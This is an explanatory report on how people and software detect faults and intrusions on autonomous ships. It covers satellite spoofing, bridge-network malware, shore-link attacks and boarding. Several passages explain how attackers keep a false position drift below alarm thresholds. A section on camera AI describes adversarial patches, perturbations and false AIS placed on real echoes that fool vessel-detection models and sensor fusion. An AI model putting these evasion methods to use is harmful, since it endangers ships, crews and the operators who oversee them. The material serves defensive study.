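# Human oversight of autonomous vessels: checking system behaviour and detecting intrusions

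## What is an autonomous vessel, and who watches over it?

An autonomous vessel is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026 but has not yet made mandatory. The definition covers both a fully crewed cargo ship whose software steers around other traffic at night and a ship with nobody on board that an officer steers from an office on land. A ship qualifies only if software or people ashore supplement or replace work that the onboard crew (the master, officers and operational staff physically on the ship) would otherwise do to control it, so more automation alone is not enough.

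A human master remains responsible for the ship, however automated it is. Owners and regulators count on somebody, at sea or ashore, to notice when a system behaves incorrectly or an intruder interferes with it. Intrusion means any unauthorised access to or interference with a vessel or its shore systems, such as malicious software on the bridge network, a false satellite signal or armed men boarding the ship. It is unclear whether people are good at noticing these problems, or whether they notice them as well from a desk ashore as from the bridge.

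Large ships without a crew are still rare. IMO's announcement of the Code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited", with a growing number on trial. Testifying for the US Government Accountability Office in *Coast Guard*, Von Ah (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that autonomous ships were not widely used. US port captains had received 48 requests involving the technology since 2024, but this is not a count of ships, because a request can concern a single test. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper from IACS, the association of the societies that set technical standards for ships, describes pilot projects that include remote-controlled ferries and long autonomous voyages by a large commercial ship under its crew's supervision. When the same societies reviewed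 their technical resolutions in 2017, they found 191 that required somebody on board.

Most recent ventures in AI navigation only assist the bridge team, though the shipowner Polaris is evaluating an unmanned bridge on the open ocean, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Most truly autonomous vessels are used in defence or research, according to Maritime Journal's *Embracing autonomy in commercial marine*. OE Digital distinguishes MASS from uncrewed surface vessels, which are smaller robots that people control remotely or that follow a pre-programmed mission. Because so few large uncrewed ships are in service, evidence on how well people oversee them has to come mostly from crewed ships, simulators, trials and these smaller craft.

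### From the satellite receiver to the rudder

A ship's bridge relies on half a dozen instruments for information about the ship and its surroundings. The satellite receiver calculates position, velocity and time using global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. The gyrocompass measures heading, the speed log measures speed, and the echo sounder measures water depth. Radar sends out pulses and times the echoes from coasts and other ships. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed to each other by radio. Longo, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrum of Liability*, describe how such instruments send their readings over the ship's network as standardised messages, which the bridge displays and recorders collect. The main navigation display is ECDIS, an electronic chart that shows the ship's position.

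Some instruments are easier to deceive than others. GNSS and AIS depend on radio transmissions from outside the ship, so an attacker with a transmitter can interfere with both. The attacker can drown out a satellite signal (jamming) or replace it with a false one (spoofing). *Maritime Cybersecurity* (2024) explains that many GNSS signals are open and unencrypted. AIS cannot confirm who sent a message, and because its messages lack timestamps, an attacker can record genuine ones and replay them later. The gyrocompass, speed log and echo sounder take their measurements on the ship, so a false satellite signal does not alter their readings, although an intruder on the ship's network might alter the messages they send.

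A wrong satellite position affects other systems on and around the ship. ECDIS plots it, the ship's AIS broadcasts it to everyone nearby, and other equipment takes its time from the receiver's clock. Radar echoes stay correct, but software that overlays them on the chart draws them around the false position. Near land, an officer can see that the echo of the coast doesn't match the charted coastline, but in mid-ocean there is no coast to compare.

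That comparison is an independent check, meaning that it uses a source the suspected attack cannot also have falsified. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) argues that software should do such checks on autonomous vessels, and discusses a method that estimates the ship's position from radar and the electronic chart, without satellites.

If GNSS drops out altogether, ECDIS may fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates the vessel's current position from its last good position, compass heading, speed and the time elapsed. Nothing external corrects the estimate, so errors accumulate. A log that measures speed through the water does not detect a current, so an unnoticed current of one knot adds one nautical mile of error every hour.

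*Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of cybersecurity with military mariners, uses a modest ship about 90 metres long as its example. The ship has two ECDIS units, two GNSS receivers, two radars, a gyrocompass, a magnetic compass and no paper charts. Its autopilot can hold a heading using only a compass, but it needs a position to follow a charted track. With track control on, a false position therefore moves the rudder automatically. If the bridge controls are no longer trustworthy, people on board can still operate the steering and propulsion locally, at the machinery.

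An autonomous navigation system takes the officer's place in this chain. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a general architecture with three layers. Navigation locates the ship and everything around it, guidance chooses a path, and control turns the path into rudder and engine commands. The navigation layer relies on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several instruments into one picture. In *NavEYE* (2026), a system for intelligent surface vehicles, a data hub decodes messages from radar, AIS, GNSS and gyrocompass, and a computer matches them to objects in the camera image. GNSS and the gyrocompass provide the common frame of reference for this matching, so a false position can misplace the ship on the chart and also disrupt the comparison between the other sensors.

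### The link to shore

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which qualified people, called remote operators, can operate some or all of its functions. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic parts of one control station. Communication software exchanges data with the ship, an interface turns the data into images, sounds and sometimes touch, and the operator builds a mental picture from these and sends commands back the same way. The operator bases every decision on sensor data. The weaknesses the paper identifies include a disturbed communication channel with no backup, dead zones in coverage, jamming, and an interface that gives no adequate warning when its information is out of date. If the data is out of date, the screen can show a ship on course some minutes after it has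 gone off course.

The centres now operating mostly supervise small craft. The centre described in MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) supervises uncrewed vessels that survey cable routes, checks their survey data as it arrives and coordinates several vehicles at a time. Its pilots are certified master mariners. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at the operator Ocean Infinity, describes the company's shore centre, which oversees several coastal surveillance vessels at once. Both are companies' accounts of their own services. They show that such centres exist, but not how many problems an operator notices while watching several vessels.

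### Remote control, remote supervision and autonomous operation

Under remote control, a person ashore gives the helm and engine orders and the ship carries them out. Under remote supervision, software navigates while a person ashore watches and can step in. Neurohr and colleagues, following an international standard, divide the shore operator's role more finely: the operator may monitor the ship, exercise tactical control by asking the automation for a new route or speed, or take direct control of the ship's functions. Operators can also exercise strategic control by giving instructions to a whole fleet, for instance on saving fuel.

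In autonomous operation, software determines the ship's actions without human intervention, under conditions that its designers have specified and verified. The same software on the same ship can therefore operate autonomously or under remote supervision, depending on whether anyone is watching. This boundary is not sharp. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes one commercial version of supervision for the supplier Kongsberg, in which vessels navigate themselves and notify operators when they need support. If operators look closely only after a notification, the software determines when a human checks the system, and a system working from false data may not detect that it needs support.

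One voyage can mix all of these modes. IMO allows the mode to change between phases and between functions, so software might keep the lookout while a person plans the route. For example, when a small container ship makes a day's run along a coast, a remote operator might steer it off the berth and out past the breakwater, then hand over to the software and supervise.

The ship has an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and the limits within which the whole vessel may operate. These limits might include a maximum wind speed, a minimum visibility, working data coverage, and a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. One of the ship's two radars fails mid-morning. That radar is now outside its own working limits, but the ship as a whole can still run safely inside the envelope, perhaps more slowly. It therefore continues its voyage in a degraded state.

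At noon the data link drops as well. The ship is now outside its envelope and enters a predefined fallback state, such as stopping or holding position, until conditions are back within limits. It should also tell the operator, but it can't do this without the link, so the operator has to infer the change from the loss of contact. If the ship could not stay in the fallback state, for example because it began drifting towards rocks, contingency plans would take over, which might include calling a tug.

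The link returns and the voyage resumes. Near the destination, the software sets a course too close to a dredger, and the operator uses the override, which means taking control of a function that is running autonomously or remotely. The operator then keeps direct control into the harbour. Neurohr and colleagues use much the same case, in which a ship hands over control on its way to a difficult berth and a crew on board can also take some of the tasks.

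This scheme handles attacks poorly. The ship relies largely on its own sensors to determine whether it is inside its envelope, so a spoofed position can leave every reading within limits while the ship heads for a shoal. The fallback state may not help either, because a ship that holds position by satellite will move when the spoofed position shifts.

### Where the human check sits

The person who might catch this can be on board or ashore, or nobody may be watching at the time. Someone on board can look out, listen and use the local controls. Someone ashore relies on what the ship measures and the link delivers. When nobody is watching, the master is still responsible for the ship, but a person can check what happened only afterwards, from the logs. Few operators would currently plan a whole voyage that way, but a supervised ship with no crew is unwatched whenever the link fails, and arguably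 whenever its operator is busy with another vessel.

The people who oversee an autonomous vessel have two jobs, wherever they sit. The first is to verify that its systems behave as intended, which means comparing what the ship does with what it should do by checking whether it is on its track, whether the engine responded to the last order, and whether the depth under the keel matches the chart. The second is to recognise an attack, which means working out why something is wrong or finding an intruder when nothing seems wrong.

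A person can do well at either checking a system's behaviour or detecting intrusions and fail at the other. An officer who sees the ship's position jump, switches to the second receiver and logs a bad antenna has checked the system well. But if spoofing caused the jump, the officer has missed an attack, and switching may not work because the second receiver picks up the same signals. An intruder could also copy files from the bridge network for a month while the ship stays perfectly on course, and watching the ship's behaviour would not reveal it.

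### Why a fault and an attack look alike

IMO defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. An attack can produce the same symptoms, because the data on the operator's screen has already passed through the receiver and its software. The ship's position can disappear from the screen because water got into the antenna cable or because someone ten miles away switched on a jammer. A physical intrusion can also look like a fault. When a deck camera on an uncrewed ship goes dark, the operator sees the same black image whether the cause is salt, a blown fuse or a boarder covering the lens.

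Longo and colleagues describe a case from the marine insurer Gard in which a vessel in the Red Sea lost its GPS signal and continued on the dead-reckoned position shown on its electronic chart display (ECDIS). Hours later the crew noticed an odd colour in the water and took it for seaweed, and the ship ran onto coral at 11.3 knots. External tracking data put the ship more than 40 nautical miles from the position shown on the display. Longo and colleagues argue that from bridge records alone it is nearly impossible to tell interference from a receiver fault or a wrong setting. They propose a recorder of raw radio signals for investigators to use after an accident. During an incident, a crew on board can also look outside or take a radar range. A remote operator is worse placed, because much of the data they receive is the same kind of processed data the investigators had.

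Attacks differ from faults because an attacker can study the ship's defences and adapt to them. Suppose each of two satellite receivers is badly wrong for one hour in ten thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong together for about one hour in a hundred million, so a second receiver is an excellent safeguard against independent faults. But a spoofer in range can feed the same false signal to both receivers, so they will agree even though both are wrong.

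A ship might raise an alarm when satellite position and dead reckoning drift apart by more than half a mile in ten minutes. An attacker who knows the threshold can shift the false position by 0.3 miles every ten minutes and put the ship nearly two miles off course within an hour. Longo and colleagues assume attackers of roughly this kind, who can vary the power, timing and direction of their signals. These attackers also want plausible deniability, so part of their aim is to make the attack look like a fault.

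Signs of adaptation are strong evidence of an attacker, but their absence does not rule one out, because many attacks do not adapt. A jammer in a conflict zone, for example, affects every ship in range, including ones its operator doesn't know about, and the crew of a passing freighter will see no more adaptation than they would from a broken cable.

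## What traces do attacks leave, and which can the vessel's own software detect?

Some attacks on a ship shut equipment down, while others change a displayed number by less than most people would notice. The table below sorts attacks by what a person on the bridge or at a remote operator's desk could observe. The ship's sensors include cameras, radios and door switches as well as the navigation instruments.

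| Kind of attack | What sensors record | What a program could detect | What a person could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud (jamming, ransomware) | Radio noise and lost satellites under jamming; nothing unusual under ransomware | Missing positions, encrypted files, computers that stop responding | Alarms, blank screens, a ransom demand |
| Slow (a false position that drifts) | A satellite signal that looks healthy; correct heading, speed and depth | A growing gap between the satellite position and other sources | A coast, buoy or depth that doesn't fit the chart |
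| Consistent (malware that alters several displays together) | Correct readings at the instruments themselves | Changed files or odd network traffic, but no conflict between the displays | A difference between the screens and the view outside |
| On machine vision | An ordinary image, perhaps with a strange pattern in it | Disagreement between camera, radar and AIS | A ship that the software has missed or mislabelled |
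| On the shore link or the remote operations centre | A weak or noisy link, or nothing unusual if the attacker has a valid password | Late or missing data, unusual logins, commands with no valid signature | A frozen picture, or a ship that does something nobody ordered |
| Boarding | A small craft on radar, movement on deck, an open door | Door and motion alarms, a camera that goes dark | People, boats, noise, damage |

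Real attacks often combine jamming and spoofing. *Real-World Spoofing Detection and Characterization Using Low-Cost Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses recordings from two cheap satellite receivers on a ship bound for Haifa in the summer of 2024. Jamming was intermittent along the route and grew stronger near the coast. About 10 kilometres offshore, one receiver's reported position jumped to Beirut airport. By then the jamming had saturated the receiver's automatic gain control, a measure of incoming radio power that might otherwise have revealed the false signal.

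Ransomware is obvious to whoever uses the infected computer, but it may not affect navigation. *Perspectives on the Cybersecurity of the Integrated Navigation System* (Oruc, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) lists a tanker near the Finnish port of Naantali whose administration server caught ransomware from a flash drive in 2019. Software that checks the ship's position would probably have found nothing wrong. The paper also lists a 2019 incident near the island of Elba in which someone created 3,742 ghost ships on AIS. So many ships around one small island make the attack obvious, but a single ghost ship on a sensible course would look like ordinary traffic until somebody noticed that radar showed no echo there.

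Attackers also have many places to start. Guidelines from iTrust (2023), a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, map the attack surface of a remotely controlled ship with no crew. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in or interfere. iTrust divides it into four systems:

- the remote operations centre, which attackers could enter through a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an unlocked door;
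- the communication links, which they could jam, overload, overhear or imitate;
- the ship controller, which runs the engines, mooring, stability and cargo;
- the navigation system, which locates the ship, plans its route and avoids collisions.

False data can pass from one of these systems to another. The route planner gets obstacle data from the collision avoidance system, which gets it from cameras, radar and AIS, so a false AIS message can produce a bad route even when the planner works correctly. Some of the attacks that iTrust describes would not show up on a chart. For example, false readings from mooring-line tension sensors could hide a dangerous load at the berth, and false stability data could hide a leak. iTrust compiled the map from published research and expert advice, so the map shows where attacks are conceivable but not how often they happen or how many software would catch.

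### Rule checks on navigation messages

The simplest detection software reads the messages that the instruments already send over the ship's network. It compares the position, speed and other values in each message with fixed limits and with earlier messages, and raises an alarm when a value breaks a rule. Spravil, Hemminghaus and colleagues published a program of this kind in *MANA*. In its example settings, the program raises an alarm if the ship appears to exceed 30 knots, turn faster than 7.5 degrees a second, rise or sink more than a metre from sea level, or be on land. It also compares the satellites' positions in the sky with their known orbits, checks that signal strength is within the normal range, and monitors the drift of the receiver's clock.

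These rules catch crude attacks, such as a false position that jumps to an airport and so puts the ship on land. But a false drift of half a metre per second (about one knot) can pass every rule, because the ship still appears to be afloat, at sea level and moving at a believable speed.

Another of the program's rules has a better chance of detecting a false position that moves slowly. It compares the positions from two receivers whose antennas are a known distance apart, and raises an alarm when the distance between those positions falls below half the true value. A single spoofing transmitter tends to give both receivers the same position, so the apparent distance shrinks towards zero however slow the movement. With antennas only four metres apart, the rule leaves two metres for ordinary receiver error, so it should work better on a ship with widely spaced antennas.

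The published test of these rules is fairly easy. *Detecting Maritime GPS Spoofing Attacks Based on NMEA Sentence Integrity Monitoring* (2023), the paper behind the program, simulates attackers who replay old recordings, rebroadcast live signals after a delay, or construct signals that slowly shift the ship's position. Fraunhofer's *MARitime SIMulated (MARSIM) Dataset for GPS Spoofing Detection* (2023) contains the simulated traffic. Each run lasts 120 seconds and follows one ship heading north at constant velocity. A drift of half a metre per second shifts the position by only 60 metres in that time, and the runs include none of the turns or changing currents that could hide a drift or set off a false alarm.

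Kriezis and colleagues used real signals to test an algorithm, taken from an aviation standard, that looks for interference by checking signal strength and the number of satellites in use. On one receiver it was right 94% of the time, with 4% false positives, but on the other its accuracy was below 13%. They concluded that the high score was a coincidence. The first receiver also used a frequency that the attack did not affect, and it seems to have rejected some false signals because they conflicted with signals on that frequency. That left fewer than five satellites, which triggered the algorithm.

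Detection also depended on when the receiver was switched on. A receiver already running before the attack could register a sudden jump in its position and clock. One that started up during the attack would have no earlier values to compare, and of the measures tested, only signal strength was clearly useful in that case. Checking the orbit data in the signal did not help, because the spoofer sent the correct data and mostly updated it within 18 seconds of the real satellites.

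### What many ships can reveal together

A spoofer that covers a wide area shifts the positions that many ships broadcast over AIS at the same time. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for this pattern in data from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicts each ship's next position from its recent motion. It flags a reported position that is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, is on land or implies a speed above 60 knots. If it flags at least 70% of a ship's reports in half an hour, it records an episode. It then looks for places where the episodes of several ships coincide.

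The search found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. One was at the spot in the Red Sea where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025. Spoofing there was already under way in January. A master or route planner with that information could have avoided the area or prepared other ways to determine the ship's position.

This method is much less useful as an alarm on board. It needs half an hour of bad data to confirm an episode, and a ship at 15 knots travels seven and a half nautical miles in that time. It deliberately leaves out attacks on a single ship. It also misses slow drift, because each new report updates the prediction, so the gap between the two never reaches 5 kilometres. Requiring several ships to agree doesn't remove every false alarm. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a similar system, reduced false positives this way, but in busy areas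 some data gaps and false jumps back to port still passed its filters.

### Comparing the satellite position with a prediction

To detect a slow drift, the ship needs a prediction of its position that relies as little as possible on the satellites. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys developed a method that uses only the satellite receiver, the gyrocompass and the speed log. Sizeable ships carry all three, and the calculation could run in ordinary electronic chart (ECDIS) software.

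The software uses dead reckoning, corrected for the estimated current, to predict the ship's position at the next test. It then subtracts this prediction from the position the receiver reports. The difference, called the innovation, has a north component and an east component.

A gap of 100 metres means little if the prediction is usually 200 metres out, and a great deal if it is usually 10 metres out. So the software squares the innovation and scales it by the error it expects. If that error has the same standard deviation σ in both directions, the calculation is:

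q = (north² + east²) / σ²

This makes q the squared length of the gap, measured in standard deviations. The general formula is q = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the innovation and S is the covariance matrix of its expected errors. It allows for errors that are correlated or larger in one direction than another.

The software raises an alarm when q exceeds a threshold λ. If there is no attack and the model of the errors is right, q follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds λ is e^(−λ/2). If the shipowner accepts a false alarm in 0.1% of tests, then e^(−λ/2) = 0.001, so λ = 2 ln 1000, or about 13.8. The square root of 13.8 is about 3.7, so the alarm sounds when the gap is more than 3.7 standard deviations. With a test every 20 minutes, the ship would have a false alarm about once every two weeks.

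Suppose a spoofer makes the reported position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The autopilot steers the other way to keep the reported position on the track. After 20 minutes the ship is 600 metres off its track, but the chart shows it on track. The compass has registered the extra steering, so the predicted position and the satellite position are now 600 metres apart. But a ship steering against a real current of 0.5 metres per second would produce the same gap.

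If the current is uncertain by 0.5 metres per second, the prediction after 20 minutes has a standard deviation of 600 metres. The receiver's own error of a few metres adds almost nothing. A gap of 600 metres therefore gives q = 600² / 600² = 1, far below the alarm threshold of 13.8. Even with random errors added to the false drift, the probability of an alarm is below 1%. The gap would have to exceed about 2,200 metres to reach the threshold.

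Better knowledge of the current, from wind and current measurements or a good forecast, would reduce this uncertainty. In shallow water, a speed log that tracks the seabed could also help, because it measures the ship's speed over the ground. If the uncertainty falls to 0.1 metres per second, σ falls to 120 metres. The same 600-metre gap is then five standard deviations, q is 25, and the alarm sounds. For this attack, the alarm sounds only if the uncertainty is below about 0.13 metres per second, or a quarter of a knot. An attacker could respond by slowing the drift to 0.3 metres per second, which would reduce q to 9. The ship would then take 33 minutes to go 600 metres off track, giving other checks more time to detect the attack.

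A radar range to a charted headland measures the ship's position directly, so it avoids the problem of the current. Bhatti and Humphreys expect security to improve if ships make full use of such comparisons, but they note that radar echoes often match the chart poorly even in normal conditions, because tides move the shoreline and both the chart and the radar have errors. Software that makes this comparison has to tolerate some mismatch, so near the coast, too, an attacker can introduce some position error without being detected.

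The time between tests also matters. After each test, the software largely resets its starting point to the satellite position, so the next test measures only the drift since then. If tests are frequent, each gap is small, but if they are too rare, the ship may reach danger before the next one. In the example above, longer intervals would not help, because the drift and the uncertainty grow at the same rate. Bhatti and Humphreys instead assume a current that changes every few minutes. Its effects partly cancel out over a longer interval, so a steady false drift becomes easier to detect.

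The best interval was calculated to be about 100 minutes for a ship that must stay within 3 kilometres of its track and accepts one false alarm a month. Even so, the attacks hardest to detect had a two-in-three chance of pushing the ship past the limit before any alarm. The risk was close to zero with at least 7 kilometres of room, and above 90% with 400 metres or less. The method is therefore much better suited to the open ocean than to a harbour approach, where a small error can put a ship aground.

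Recordings from a live spoofing trial on a 65-metre yacht in 2013 supported this. Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the data through their detector, with a test every 250 seconds and a limit of 200 metres. It did not detect the false drift of 0.5 metres per second until the yacht was past the limit. When the drift rose to 2 metres per second, the detector caught it before the yacht was 700 metres off track in four of five runs. The runs differed only in the timing of the tests. The yacht's speed log was not working, so the detector had to assume a constant speed of 15 knots. A working log might have improved the result somewhat.

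### Malware on the bridge network

A spoofer changes the signal before it reaches the receiver, while malware can leave the receiver alone and change its data on the way to the screen. Lund, Hareide and Jøsok (2018), in *An Attack on an Integrated Navigation System*, tested such malware at sea near Bergen in August 2017, with help from the Norwegian navy. They infected one of the ship's chart computers, and in all four test runs its displayed position drifted away from the real one. In one run, the false position moved by about 0.9 metres per second, while an uninfected computer on the same bridge kept plotting the correct track.

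The infected chart computer raised a position alarm because it received satellite positions by two routes, the ship's network and an older serial cable, and the malware had altered only the network data. Lund and colleagues think more sophisticated malware could alter both. The alarm showed the operator that the two positions disagreed, but did not indicate that malware was the cause. The computer had no antivirus software, and when Lund and colleagues submitted the malware to a service that runs 60 antivirus programs, only two flagged it as unsafe.

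The researchers had better access than most attackers would, including technical documents, a copy of the chart software and a visit to an identical ship. But they needed less than two person-months of work, and they argue that a government or a large criminal group could buy most of what they were given.

An intrusion detection system on the network receives a copy of the traffic and looks for patterns from known attacks or for departures from normal behaviour, such as a new device, a computer that suddenly sends commands, or twice the usual number of position messages. This method suits ship networks because the same few devices send the same kinds of messages all day. However, the system would not have caught false positions of the kind used near Bergen, because that malware changed the data after it reached the chart computer, and the traffic on the network was correct. Detecting the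 malware would take software on the chart computer that checks for changed files, or a comparison with another display.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Basels, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2025) attacked the network of a real ship's bridge set up on land. They connected a laptop and sent false data, but the electronic chart and radar display ignored it at first because both gave priority to data from their serial cables. The team had to interrupt those cables before they could change the ship's position, heading, speed and AIS data at will, suddenly or gradually.

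The radar was easier to manipulate. Its images crossed the network on their way to the screen, and the team could add, move and remove echoes. Fragments of the real image stayed visible on the electronic chart, where an alert officer might notice them, but not on the radar display itself. Radar is a good independent check against a false satellite signal, but not against an intruder who can reach the network that carries the radar image. The setup had no duplicate sensors and no data on depth, rudder or propulsion, so a real ship would have more sources to compare.

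In both tests, an old serial cable hindered the attacker. Replacing such cables with a single modern network would remove one of the few separate paths the data now takes. Other defences may be slow to arrive. Oruc and colleagues reviewed 57 studies on the security of ship navigation systems and found that many had no real-world evaluation and that many of the proposed solutions were not on sale to ship operators.

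### Authenticating the satellite signal

Cryptography could stop some spoofing before any of these comparisons are needed. The satellite operator uses a secret key to generate a code that no one without the key can produce, and adds it to the navigation message. The receiver checks the code before trusting the message. Without this code, an attacker can predict most of the message. In the trials described in Inside GNSS's *Real World Spoofing Trials and Mitigation*, most bits in the civil GPS message repeated or followed a pattern, apart from occasional updates.

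*Validation of a Combined GNSS Correction and NMA L-Band Service Against Spoofing* reports tests in which a commercial signal generator fed false positions and times to professional receivers. Authentication was a valuable addition to spoofing detection, especially when it covered all four global satellite systems rather than only Europe's Galileo.

However, authentication only proves where the message came from. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them a moment later sends a valid message with the wrong timing, and the receiver may calculate a false position from it. Kriezis and colleagues warn that an advanced spoofer with a live satellite feed could include the authentication data in its signals. The spoofer near Haifa seems to have had such a feed. Authentication also does not detect malware that changes the position after the receiver has checked the message.

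### Deceiving the cameras

An autonomous ship may use a neural network to find other vessels in its camera images, and these networks make mistakes that people don't. An attacker can exploit those mistakes with a perturbation, which is a slight change across the image that a person would hardly notice. An attacker can also use a patch, a printed pattern that stops the software from recognising the ship that carries it. A person looking at the same image would probably still see a ship, perhaps with a strange pattern on its side.

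Sensors that work in different ways are harder to fool at the same time. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) describes a system that combines several sources, such as cameras, radar and AIS, and reports a confidence score that takes possible attacks into account. If the camera software finds no ship where radar shows a large echo, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the camera. The researchers designed the system to support people in a remote operations centre, and tested attacks and defences at sea and in quantitative comparisons.

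Their system reduced loss, a measure of the model's error, by up to 100% for successful patch and spoofing attacks, but by at most 35% for perturbation attacks on several inputs at once. These are best cases, so the typical benefit was smaller. Walter and colleagues also found that an attacker could fool a basic system of this type by placing false AIS messages where a small real object, such as a buoy, already gave a radar echo and a camera detection. All three sources then indicated an object there but misidentified it.

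Software can also check whether a vessel moves the way its type should, which might expose an armed drone boat disguised as a fishing boat. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates this idea. The check could only work once the disguised boat moves in a way a fishing boat wouldn't.

### The shore link and the deck

The ship can check its link to shore with fairly standard methods. Both ends send short messages at regular intervals, so a gap reveals a lost connection. A time stamp on each message reveals stale data, and a digital signature on each command lets the ship reject orders from anyone without the right key. These methods also help against replay attacks, which iTrust describes for cameras and microphones, where the attacker replaces a live feed with a recording. But if the attacker inserts the recording before the ship adds its time stamp, the false feed will look current.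 The operator could then turn the camera or switch on a deck light and see whether the picture changes.

None of this stops somebody who has a genuine password. A malicious employee, or an attacker who has tricked an employee into giving up a login, sends commands with valid signatures. Software might detect that the login came at an odd hour or that the command made no sense for the voyage. But operators also send unusual commands in emergencies, and rejecting them could cause an accident.

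Physical intruders leave more familiar traces. Radar or a thermal camera can pick up a small boat that approaches and matches the ship's speed. Door sensors, motion detectors and cameras can follow people once they are aboard. Software can require detections from two of these sensors before it alerts the remote operator, because spray, birds and loose equipment will set off any one of them. Small boats are also common near the coast, and most have innocent reasons to come close.

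iTrust points out that intruders with physical access to the vessel could disable alarms and then tamper with equipment or help with a digital attack. If they also jam the link to the operator, the operator would notice only a lost connection, which is far more common than a boarding.

### What software leaves for a person to catch

Software is good at detecting sudden or physically impossible changes, but much worse at detecting a false drift that stays within the normal error of the prediction. To catch such a drift, or malware that has altered every display, a person needs information that the software didn't have, such as a compass bearing to a lighthouse, a depth that is too shallow for the charted position, or a radio call from a pilot who can see the ship. An operator who looks at the position and radar picture that the software has already checked adds little.

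A person also has to work out what caused an alarm. The position alarm near Bergen would have sounded the same for a faulty receiver as for malware. A faulty receiver calls for a switch to the spare, while malware may require the crew to stop trusting the whole network. Few of the methods above can distinguish between these causes. Some problems will not produce an alarm. iTrust notes that the remotely controlled ships it studied cannot detect when a situation is beyond their abilities and hand back control, so they depend on operators who actively look for problems.

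False alarms make this harder. The innovation test in the example produces one every two weeks on each ship, so an operator with ten ships would get about five a week from that test alone. If real attacks are much rarer, nearly every alarm will be false, and the operator will have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

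## Do crews on board notice when their systems are being deceived?

Crews usually notice when their satellite position disappears or jumps to an airport. When a false position drifts slowly from the true one, many crews take several minutes to notice, and some never do. The evidence is thin, because only a few simulator experiments have tested bridge teams directly, mostly with students or small groups, and there is rarely a clear account of what the crew saw in accidents blamed on spoofing.

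### What the crew of a spoofed yacht could see

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys took a GPS spoofer aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, the 65-metre yacht whose recordings they later used to test their detector. The spoofer received genuine signals through an antenna on the aft deck and transmitted false ones towards the yacht's antennas above the bridge. The captain and his deck crew tried to keep the yacht within 200 metres of a planned route through open water in the Mediterranean.

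The spoofer then made the reported position slide sideways at half a metre per second, which looked like a current to those on the bridge. The captain steered slightly against it, which took the yacht off its planned line while the chart showed it close to that line. At 15 knots, a heading change of just under 4 degrees cancels such a drift, and crews routinely make corrections like that for wind and tide.

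Once the yacht was 200 metres off its track, the researchers raised the drift to 2 metres per second, which takes a heading correction of about 15 degrees to cancel. They meant this stage to be obvious, but the captain could still hold the reported position inside the corridor while the yacht went 700 metres off track.

Because the crew cooperated with the trial, it doesn't show whether an unsuspecting captain would have become suspicious at 4 degrees, or at 15. Such a captain would have had little to go on, though. The chart looked normal, the yacht responded to the helm, and the only oddity was a current that nobody had forecast.

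Near land, the crew would have had more signs of the spoofing. Many radars can use the satellite position to hold the land still on the screen, and on such a display spoofing makes the coast appear to move. However, Bhatti and Humphreys suspect that this, or a mismatch between radar and chart, would only confuse a crew that had never considered spoofing, because such oddities usually mean an equipment problem. They add that many crews don't lay the radar image over the chart, or wouldn't trust it as a check on their position.

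### Bridge teams under simulated attack

A simulator exercise at a British university came closer to testing whether people notice. Teams of five or six took a 393-metre container ship through the traffic lanes off Land's End, in and out of fog. The instructors moved the ship's satellite position 300 metres east every two minutes, a drift of 2.5 metres per second. This was five times as fast as the gentle stage of the yacht trial.

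Final-year cadets and navigators with moderate experience took eight minutes on average to spot the drift in position, which had reached 1.2 kilometres by then. The watch lasted only ten minutes, so eight is close to the longest time the exercise could record. A group of senior navigators spotted the drift almost at once and took another 15 seconds to check it and tell the rest of the bridge.

The less experienced teams could have done the same by switching on the radar overlay, which would have shown a visible gap between the radar coastline and the charted one. Some participants doubted the display but didn't know how to check it. The setting may also have slowed the cadets down, because an instructor had prepared the bridge and they may have assumed that the equipment was set up correctly. A new officer joining a ship is in much the same position, though, so this may not be as artificial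 as it sounds. A more serious limitation is that only a few experienced navigators took part, and their speed may not be typical.

Trained naval teams did better than the cadets. In *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions* (PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing), Castro (2022) tested six piloting teams from the Portuguese Navy, 42 people in total, in the navy's navigation simulator. Each team took a ship along a route in the port of Lisbon, which they knew well. They had normal satellite signals on the first leg, spoofing on the second and jamming for the rest.

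Five of the six teams detected both kinds of interference within three minutes. Castro chose that threshold because a team reports its position about every three minutes, so a slower team would pass on false information more than once. The sixth team took nine minutes to detect the spoofing and reported the false position throughout the leg.

The way these teams work probably helped them. One person runs the electronic chart (ECDIS), another plots positions on a chart, another watches the radar, and they report aloud to the navigator in a regular cycle. Several people therefore soon hear a false satellite position compared with a position from another source. On a merchant ship in open water, one officer may do all of this, perhaps with a lookout. The sample is also very small, and five successes out of six teams are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

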